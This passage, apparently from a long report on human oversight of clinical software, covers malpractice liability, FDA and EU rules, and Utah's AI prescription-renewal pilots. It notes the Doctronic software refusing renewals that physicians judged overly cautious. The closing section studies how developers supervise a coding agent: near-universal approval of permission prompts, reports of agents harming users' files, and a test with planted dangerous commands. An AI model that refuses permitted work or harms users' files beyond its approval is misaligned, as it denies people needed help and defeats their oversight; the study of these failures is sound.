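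The learned intermediary doctrine gives makers further protection. Courts developed it for prescription drugs, where a company's duty is to warn the doctor rather than the patient, because the doctor knows the patient and decides whether to prescribe. If the company gave the doctor an adequate warning, a patient who sues it for failing to warn will normally lose. A developer of decision support can similarly argue that it told clinicians what the software couldn't do and left the decision to them.

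Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* describes an imaginary hospital tool that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts a nurse when the predicted risk of sepsis reaches 25%. If one patient's score stays at 20%, and the nurse is reassured and overlooks the patient's confusion and fast breathing, the patient's lawyers would argue that a competent nurse would have noticed these signs anyway. They might also blame the hospital for how it set up the tool. To win against the developer, they would need to find a specific flaw in the design, and the developer would answer that nurses were always supposed to examine their patients.

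If the software instead starts antibiotics itself at 25% and does nothing below that, nobody at the bedside makes the decision, so a lawsuit would have to target the hospital's choice to install the software or the developer's design. This is the main reason responsibility shifts towards the maker when software acts, though some stays with the people who install, program and maintain the machine. Mello and Guha describe a case in which someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, which then gave a lethal dose of morphine. The defendants were the physicians, a technician and the clinic.

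Federal law can also protect the maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred most state-law claims about the safety of devices that have passed premarket approval, the strictest review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Implantable defibrillators go through that review. If one gives an unnecessary shock, the patient has no doctor to blame for the decision and little chance of winning a suit against the manufacturer, unless the manufacturer broke FDA requirements.

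### What the court records show

Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some of them outside health care. Fifty-one is very few, given how long hospitals have used software.

Mello and Guha's clearest example of misplaced trust is *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023). A heart-screening program classified a young patient as normal despite a family history of heart defects. The physicians relied on that result, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the physicians go to trial, on the allegation that they should have scrutinised the result or reached the right answer independently. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licensing agreement, to which the patient was not a party, gave physicians the final decision.

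Telling doctors to make the final decision is a weaker defence when the software misleads them about what they have ordered. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a drug-management program's defective interface led physicians to think they had scheduled medication when they hadn't.

Plaintiffs usually find it hard to sue over software because they must show how and why a program made an error, not just that it made one. An AI model may work well for most patients but badly for some, which makes it hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted it for a particular patient. Mello and Guha found that courts don't seem to distinguish AI from older software, so a ruling about a badly designed order screen could also apply to a diagnostic model.

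These decisions are a poor guide to how often software hurts people. They leave out settlements, and lawyers are unlikely to take a case that needs an expensive investigation of a model's design. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*.

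*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports an emerging argument that a doctor could also be negligent for not using an accurate tool once it becomes standard in the field. For now, use is too uneven for such tools to be customary in most specialties.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Because there are so few real cases, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four stories. In each story, an AI system recommended either standard or nonstandard treatment, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed.

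When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended nonstandard care, they did not similarly favor rejecting the advice, even though the patient then received standard care. This is probably because people give doctors credit both for providing standard care and for following the AI's advice. They judge a doctor who does both least harshly, and give a doctor who must choose about as much credit for one as for the other.

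In Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, Stremitzer said the findings count against the common view that malpractice law will discourage the use of AI. He also said that doctors who strongly believe the AI is wrong should still not follow it. That is good medical advice, but it may increase their risk of liability.

Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested disagreement more directly. In one of their stories, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 56% when no AI was involved, 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had found it.

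With these percentages, liability could distort a doctor's decision. A doctor might think there is a 55% chance that the AI is wrong, in a case where any mistake will hurt the patient. If jurors would blame the doctor 50% of the time for a mistake shared with the AI and 73% of the time for one the AI would have prevented, following the AI gives a 0.55 × 50%, or about 28%, chance of harm and blame. Overruling it gives a 0.45 × 73%, or about 33%, chance. The doctor is legally safer following advice that is probably wrong. Most injured patients never sue, so the real risks are much smaller, but the doctor would still have the same incentive.

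Telling jurors about the AI's error rates helped the radiologist. According to Medicine@Brown (2025), when both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to one-third if they learned the AI's false omission rate. This is the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong. A low rate makes a missed bleed look like one anybody could have missed, but the rate can also be low because bleeds are rare. If one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a program that never flags anything has a false omission rate of 1%.

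The order in which a radiologist works also affects how jurors judge a mistake. In a study announced in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of mock jurors thought a radiologist who read a scan once, with the AI's result already available, had failed in their duty of care. Only 53% thought so when the radiologist read the scan alone first and then again with the AI, although the mistake and the injury were the same. Pesapane also recommends reading the scan alone first, as a protection against automation bias.

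Unlike in these experiments, jurors in real trials hear opposing experts and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims never reach a jury. In some countries, court-appointed experts effectively decide liability. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial on legal systems of this kind and conclude that following AI advice can reduce a doctor's liability. I trust the direction of the mock-jury results more than their percentages.

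### Whether fear of lawsuits produced too many alerts

Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2011) reported that vendors sharply limit hospitals' ability to change alerts because they fear liability if someone removes a warning that could have prevented a harmful prescription. A patient hurt by a missing warning can point to its absence, but a patient whose doctor overlooked one correct warning among hundreds of wrong ones can hardly prove that a shorter list would have prevented the harm. An extra alert may therefore protect the vendor a little, while adding to the number that clinicians have to dismiss.

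Kesselheim's team thought the fear was exaggerated and concluded that vendors could make warnings more selective without a high risk of litigation. US product liability law already accounts for the way too many warnings can distract people from the important ones. The team still recommended stronger regulation and international guidelines on which warnings matter most. Vendors could cite these when removing other warnings.

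Vendors' contracts also protected them. Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in 2009 that these contracts commonly made hospitals and clinicians responsible for errors, even those caused by the software. The clauses don't bind patients, but they reduced vendors' legal risk.

Comparing hospitals also suggests that lawsuits are at most part of the explanation. Doctors in Rotterdam complained about useless alerts as American doctors do, although malpractice suits are much rarer in the Netherlands. In Boston, Brigham and Women's Hospital spent years removing alerts from its own system, then got them back when it bought a commercial system, although the law hadn't changed. Vendor caution could explain this, but so could the fact that a vendor selling to hundreds of hospitals can't tailor its alerts to each one. Staff who told Khan and Schnipper why alerts accumulate mostly cited accidents, regulations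 and distrust of clinicians.

Fear of lawsuits probably helps explain why vendors make alerts hard to remove, but it is a much weaker explanation for why hospitals keep adding their own.

Doctors have better reason to worry about the alert log. A patient's lawyers can usually obtain it, and it may show that the doctor dismissed a correct warning in two seconds. "Will monitor", the most common reason for overriding an interaction alert, looks especially bad if nobody monitored the patient. The jury also sees the one alert that turned out to be right without the many wrong ones that the doctor had to deal with. Bernstein's result suggests that telling jurors how often such alerts are wrong could help the doctor, but only if the hospital has measured that rate.

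### The US test for exempt software

Device regulation determines how much evidence a developer needs before selling its software. The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in December 2016, exempts some decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the conditions for this exemption, and software must meet all four.

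- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives them recommendations.
- It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations.

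Software that handles potassium levels can be a device or exempt, depending on what it does. Software that calculates a potassium level from the analyser's signal is a device. The finished result in the record is medical information, and FDA's examples of exempt software include software that warns of low potassium when a doctor orders the heart drug digoxin. A closed-loop pump that read a sensor and set the drip itself would clearly be a device.

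FDA published its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), a law firm's analysis, found it much narrower than the 2019 draft. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that some of the guidance's limits had no basis in the statute. FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January.

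| Type of software | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a single specific recommendation | A device | Still a device, but FDA won't enforce the rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met |
| Gives a risk score for a disease | A device | FDA won't enforce the rules for some long-term scores, such as future heart disease; a score for the next 24 hours remains under regulation |
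| Supports time-critical decisions | Fails the third and fourth conditions | Fails the fourth condition only |
| Raises an alarm for an emergency such as sepsis | A device | A device |

Faruq and Deoras (2026) explained in an FDA webinar, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still counts under the fourth. Software must meet all four conditions, so urgent uses still don't qualify. In practice, the change helps software that gives one answer for a non-urgent use, such as a treatment plan for cognitive impairment.

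An antibiotic adviser like MYCIN is a borderline case for regulation. FDA's new examples of software it will not regulate include a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. But MYCIN advised on meningitis, where a delay can kill, so it would probably fail the fourth condition.

According to Akin Gump, FDA's earlier position on single answers reflected its concern in 2022 that automation bias causes more errors when software gives one output instead of a list. Most experiments on automation bias have tested single answers, so they don't show whether lists are safer. The agency loosened this rule without public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size.

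### Whether clinicians can really review the advice

The fourth condition depends on the developer's intent, so software meant to let clinicians check its reasoning can qualify even if hardly any of them do. FDA recommends meeting the condition by giving clinicians a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, what data it used and how well it performed. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data.

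This works well for simple rules. A doctor warned about an interaction between two drugs can look it up and decide whether it matters. A statistical model is harder to check, because a doctor can know how well it performed on 50,000 other patients and still not know whether it is right about this one. With Jabbour's biased models, showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray a prediction was based on barely improved their accuracy.

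Users may not check the basis for a recommendation even when doing so is easy. Lyell's experiment comes close to testing the fourth condition directly. The students who got faulty alerts missed most of the dangerous drugs, even though they could have looked up every one. Practising doctors have more experience but less time, about eight seconds per alert in Slight's model.

The FDA recognises automation bias and reasonably treats urgency as the main danger, since someone in a hurry can't consider other information. But Lyell's students and Dratsch's radiologists followed wrong advice when there was no emergency, so excluding urgent decisions leaves much of the problem in place.

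The exemption still has a good practical defence. If every vaccine reminder needed the FDA's permission, hospitals would have fewer useful reminders, and the agency would have less time for dangerous devices. A better test wouldn't have to be expensive. The FDA already says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the condition. These tests could include planted errors and count how many of them clinicians catch. That would measure whether clinicians review the advice, which is the assumption behind the exemption.

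### Makers and regulators of software that acts

Some makers of autonomous systems have accepted responsibility that makers of advisory systems usually leave to doctors. The American Medical Association's policy is that developers of autonomous AI must accept liability for its failures and misdiagnoses. IDx, which makes the autonomous eye-screening system, has accepted liability in its contracts and carries malpractice insurance. Doctronic, the company behind Utah's first pilot of AI prescribing, has also bought insurance.

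A narrow test is fairly easy to insure. In the eye-screening trial, the software missed 25 of the 198 patients with disease, or about three for every 100 people screened. If one miss in a thousand led to a $500,000 payout, the expected cost would be about $15 a test, which a company could add to its price. The assumed payout rate could be far too low or too high, but an insurer can improve the estimate as claims come in. Nobody can yet do this calculation for a general-purpose AI agent that might both advise on a rash and adjust an insulin dose.

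Accepting liability is also good evidence that a company is confident in its system, since a company that expected many serious errors would be reluctant to pay for them. But the company accepts liability only for what its contract covers. A clinic that sends a patient home after being told that its photographs are unusable would probably be liable itself.

The FDA is considering rules based on how much the AI does. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes the FDA paper's four levels of activity: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking action under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. Regulators would combine the level with how serious the consequences of a wrong output could be.

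Under the paper's approach, a developer would first test the AI on standard problems and then confirm the results clinically, for example by running it silently alongside doctors. The approach is based on medical training, with supervised practice and periodic re-examination, and it suits software that keeps changing better than a single trial does. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device companies, says the agency has been reluctant to do this in the past. It would work only if someone did the monitoring, and hospitals have often taken months to notice that an alert had broken.

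The paper is not a policy proposal. It had drawn more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year.

A more direct proposal in Congress, H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law. It would apply only where a state had authorised the AI to prescribe the drug and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the software. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It has not become law and, unless it is enacted, will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though Schweikert has reintroduced the idea before.

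H.R. 238 would remove a federal obstacle to software prescribing drugs, but it would not settle who pays when a bad prescription harms a patient. Malpractice law is designed for licensed professionals who owe the patient a duty and usually carry insurance. A state that lets software prescribe would have to decide who should take on the professional's legal responsibilities.

### European rules on oversight and defective software

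In the European Union, software is not exempt from regulation just because a user can review its recommendations. Under the EU's medical device rules, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally a medical device and usually needs an outside body's assessment before sale. AI devices that need such an assessment also count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and bring it to a stop in a safe state. The "safe state" matters in medicine because stopping an insulin pump can be more dangerous than letting it run. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, though, since the doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating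 AI output and still did worse when that output was wrong.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The Act set 2 August 2027 as their start date, and amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move it to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses outside products, such as deciding who can receive public benefits, the amendments move the date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changing the medical device rules so that Article 14 would not apply to these devices directly.

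Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive sooner, from 9 December 2026, to products that reach the market after that date. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product, while US courts still haven't settled whether it is one. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A maker can also be liable for a defect that an update introduced.

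The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case, which many American plaintiffs fail to do. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

The directive differs most from the learned intermediary doctrine when a doctor should have caught the mistake. Under the directive, a maker's liability to the patient doesn't shrink because someone else's error contributed to the harm. If defective software recommends ten times the right dose and a doctor mistakenly signs the order, the patient can claim full damages from the maker, who may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital. Makers of advisory software in Europe will therefore find it harder to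 rely on a contract that leaves the final decision to the doctor.

The directive leaves claims against doctors and hospitals to national law. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A patient whose doctor wrongly rejected the software's good advice still has to prove negligence in the ordinary way, because it wasn't the software that was defective.

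## Utah's pilots of AI that prescribes

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system authorise prescription renewals. The system comes from Doctronic, a New York start-up. Patients request renewals online, answer some questions and pay $4. Physicians check every decision at first, and the plan is for them to check fewer as evidence of safety builds up.

Utah law lets only licensed professionals prescribe, so the state had to waive its own rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can do this for a limited time so that a company can test a product. The terms for Doctronic are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which all parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year. According to the Associated Press'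 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

### From request to pharmacy

Under the agreement, the patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside company, and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name matches. It then searches Surescripts, a network with records of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed physician.

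The software then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or new allergies. It also asks about other medicines and about any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

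The software must refer a case when information conflicts, the case is complicated or falls outside the guidelines, or the medicine may be causing problems. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point. The software may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances such as opioids. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

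The approved list has 192 entries. Some, like vitamin E, are nearly harmless, but the list also includes riskier drugs such as apixaban (a blood thinner), flecainide (for abnormal heart rhythms) and furosemide (a diuretic that can dangerously lower potassium).

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch came from urgent care rather than prescription renewals. Its proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, written partly by the company's founders. The software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. Those patients had new complaints, while a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment still suits the patient.

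### The staged handover

In phase one, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, physicians review every decision after the software acts. In phase three, they review only 5–10% of renewals each month. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the software moves from level 5, where a person must approve each action, to about level 7 or 8, where it acts and people find out afterwards.

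Published accounts disagree about how long phase one lasts. Medical Economics (2026) reports that Doctronic requires physicians to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement sets a lower minimum of 250 patients across the whole system, followed by 1,000 more in phase two. The company may be applying a stricter count than the agreement requires.

The approved list has nine drug classes, so counting by class would require 2,250 approvals before the software worked alone in all of them. A single count of 250 patients spread over 192 medicines averages little more than one patient per medicine. Most of the reviews would probably be for common blood pressure pills, and physicians might never see a request for one of the rarer, riskier drugs.

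To finish phase one, Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" as well as reach the minimum, according to the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (April 2026). The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that phase one was still under way seven months after the launch, and no later phase has been publicly confirmed. The original 12 months ended in October, but a November account still described the service as open, so the state has presumably extended the pilot.

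#### How much 250 cases can show

If the software causes serious harm in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So 250 cases without serious harm are still compatible with a true rate of 1.2%, or about one in 83. By the same calculation, 1,250 cases without serious harm are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.24%, or 240 cases of serious harm per 100,000 renewals.

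Even these limits hold only if the software acted alone and someone would notice the harm. In phase one, physicians can stop a bad renewal before it does harm, so a clean record shows that the software and a physician are safe together. The renewals that physicians stopped are better evidence about the software alone. Harm may also take months to appear, and Doctronic has to report only the cases it learns about.

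#### Nolla and Legion

In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot that goes further by letting AI issue a patient's first prescription. The pilot is from Nolla Health and covers acne treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that the software can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. For now, doctors must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026).

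| | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Renew an existing prescription | Issue a new acne prescription |
| Physician approves beforehand | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5–10% of renewals each month | A weekly sample |
| Serious-event rate still possible after a clean first stage | 1.2% | 3% |
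| Serious-event rate still possible after two clean stages | 0.24% | 0.6% |

Nolla's software has a harder decision to make than Doctronic's, since it has to judge what is wrong with the patient's skin, yet it moves on after fewer cases. This is reasonable if the worst likely result is a rash or a few wasted weeks. Doctronic needs much stronger evidence because wrongly renewing a blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed.

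*Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Legion, which renews psychiatric drugs, among the state's pilots. Doctronic's list also includes many antidepressants. These renewals depend heavily on what patients report about themselves, because no blood test shows whether an antidepressant is working. A patient who is becoming manic may report feeling wonderful, and an antidepressant can make mania worse.

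More pilots are likely. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes others, including one for physical therapy after childbirth. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, mentions about 40 new proposals.

### What Doctronic's results show

Between January and September 2026, patients made 2,317 requests, and fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter at most, ended in a renewal by the AI. These figures come from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises. The totals don't show how many of the other requests went to a physician, involved a drug that wasn't on the list, or came from patients who gave up.

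The company's results for the first five months look much better. Fierce Healthcare reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. That rate would give about 1,670 recommended renewals if it applied to all 2,317 requests, so it probably excludes requests that failed at an earlier step, such as the identity check.

Doctronic also says that physicians agreed with 97% of the AI's recommended renewals, but the first physician to review a renewal agreed in only 91% of cases. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and the company counted it as agreement if either of them approved. The second physician did not review cases that the first had approved. If a second physician had reviewed every case and objected equally often, both would have approved only about 85% of renewals. Each would have objected to nine in every hundred, including three that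 they both objected to, so at least one would have objected to about 15.

Some disagreement is normal, and according to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. But these reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the software and both physicians could all reach the same wrong answer. In a letter to the state's medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't show that the tool is safe to use independently, and warned of automation bias.

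Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds in 13 renewals. If those were among the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate was at least 2%. Physicians could stop such renewals in phase one, but in phase three the prescriptions would go straight to the pharmacy. A 5–10% review sample would include about one of the 13 on average, and the patient might already have the medicine by then.

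The 13 disagreements weren't necessarily dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to then as carrying no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

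The software also declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those refusals too cautious. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That might help patients who would otherwise go without their medicine, but the physicians' earlier approvals would be weaker evidence about the changed software.

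### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, and that otherwise a patient could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

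The state refused the next day, saying that a physician was still approving every renewal, so the pilot was operating at the normal standard of care. It also said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. The state answered the claim of immediate danger well, but it didn't settle the board's main objection, which was to letting the software later work alone.

The consumer organisation Public Citizen (2026) also supported suspension, and the American College of Physicians opposed any move to autonomy without independent evidence. In July, Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists overseeing the programme was a doctor.

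The state has since given physicians a larger role. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June record a discussion with outside experts about forming a working group, and Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, later told Fierce Healthcare that the group existed. Ten volunteer clinicians are also checking the company's results. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, had criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. The volunteers' checks partly address that criticism, but they are no substitute for an official audit.

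### Whether the software needs the patient's record

A pharmacy record can show that a patient collected furosemide last month, but not that their potassium was 2.4 yesterday. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges this limitation, describing the electronic health record as a clinical narrative and the Surescripts data as only a "fill record". A new diagnosis, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision last week to stop a drug may appear in the health record but not in the Surescripts data.

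Jaiswal and colleagues argue in *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription*, a commentary in JAMA Internal Medicine, that no public document shows the system can see laboratory results or physicians' notes. Nonalgorithmic quotes them as writing, "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." This is a serious weakness in the referral rules. Asking patients about their tests helps, but many don't know their results.

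In May, the state decided that before renewing a prescription, Doctronic must recommend either obtaining the patient's record or holding a free video appointment, and must record why any patient declined. The state had also considered requiring one of these two steps, or changing nothing.

The memo's best argument is that ordinary renewals are often no more careful than the AI's. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a long queue of requests with little individual review, and a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's permission. Requiring full records would hold the AI to a higher standard than many people are held to. But the emergency refill is meant to cover a gap of about a month, while Doctronic can renew the same drug repeatedly. The memo also concedes that past records help most in long-term treatment.

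The office's other argument is weaker. It says that the approved list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so the record would add little. Yet the same memo proposes requiring current laboratory results for apixaban and two other drugs that reduce clotting, and a blood test for people taking the diuretic chlorthalidone. It proposes no such test for furosemide. (It also recommends removing flecainide, and the state's slides say that one drug has come off the list.)

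Under a strict rule, people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate, could still use the service by accepting the free video appointment. This addresses the memo's concern that such a rule would shut them out. A physician can't measure potassium over video but can notice that a patient needs a test. The strict rule seems worth the inconvenience for drugs that can cause serious harm when a laboratory value changes, but it would be excessive for vitamin E.

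### The case for access and lower cost

Many people in Utah struggle to see a doctor. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, and the memo reports waits of weeks or months for new patients. A renewal costs $4, compared with $39 for the company's video visit, and it saves a rural patient a long drive. If the software can't approve a request, the patient can have a free video visit.

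Running out of medicine can be dangerous too, so a fair comparison has to count the harm from renewals that never happen. The memo cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the US are associated with people not taking their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. But his figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and a faster renewal doesn't make it more affordable. The number of deaths this service could prevent is therefore much smaller, and nobody has measured it.

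Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen raise a similar doubt in the New England Journal of Medicine, questioning whether the pilot targets a "clinically meaningful problem" (excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*). The state admitted in its early update that it had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most of those measurements for later phases. The agreement also doesn't provide for a comparison group, so if Doctronic's patients rarely miss a dose, that may be because they are unusually organised and would have renewed on time anyway.

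Convenient renewals also have a medical drawback. As the JAMA Health Forum commentary points out, doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Alan Smith, the medical board's chair, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed. Refusing someone's blood pressure pills is a harsh way to make them book an appointment, especially if none is available. The agreement's limit on repeated renewals is a sensible compromise, provided patients can get an appointment when they reach the limit.

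### Who answers for a wrong renewal

The agreement protects people from professional discipline more than it protects the company from lawsuits. The licensing division won't act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice if the company follows the rules. It also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber, even if the prescription was wrong, as long as the clinician relied on the AI and didn't deal directly with the patient.

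An injured patient keeps the right to sue. Doctronic is responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and it must cover claims against the state agencies arising from its work. The company says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But the terms of service that the state reviewed in May included a statement that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". They also disclaimed any doctor–patient relationship and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

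The AI office recommended removing the malpractice disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals, because the software was in effect exercising clinical judgement. The state's slides list changes to the terms among its improvements. Jaiswal's commentary, published in August, still describes terms that cap damages and require individual arbitration instead of a court case, though it may refer to an earlier version. Whether a court would enforce such terms is uncertain. Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't decided who is responsible, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

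Proving a mistake could also be difficult. The agreement waives the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic promises to log every decision, but the company holds those logs, which may be the best evidence of why the software approved a drug.

At $4 per renewal, Doctronic would need the fees from 125,000 renewals to cover a $500,000 payout for one serious injury, even with no other costs. Many injured patients never sue, and the company may raise its price. But 1,250 cases without serious harm could rule out only a rate of harm above about one in 417, so an insurer would need far more data to know whether $4 is enough.

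## People supervising general-purpose AI agents

A physician checking one of Doctronic's renewals judges one kind of decision, while a person supervising a general-purpose AI agent may have to judge almost anything a computer can do. Much of the evidence on how people handle this comes from Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary words, and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands on the developer's computer. Until August 2026, by default it showed an approval prompt, a request for the developer's permission, before each action.

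Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with overridden alerts, a careful user would also approve nearly all of them. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, someone who reads every prompt and refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%. The 3% that users refuse probably include many harmless commands that they didn't want.

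The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Developers can judge a plan because they know what they want, and rejecting it early wastes little work. Approving a single command often requires a security judgement that they can't make from the text on the screen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a short setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

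Many users have reduced the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Nobody knows how many sessions went well, so these reports can't show how risky automatic approval is.

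### Dangerous commands in a test

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to measure how often people catch dangerous commands. The testers worked on code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. An automatic check did far better on the same commands.

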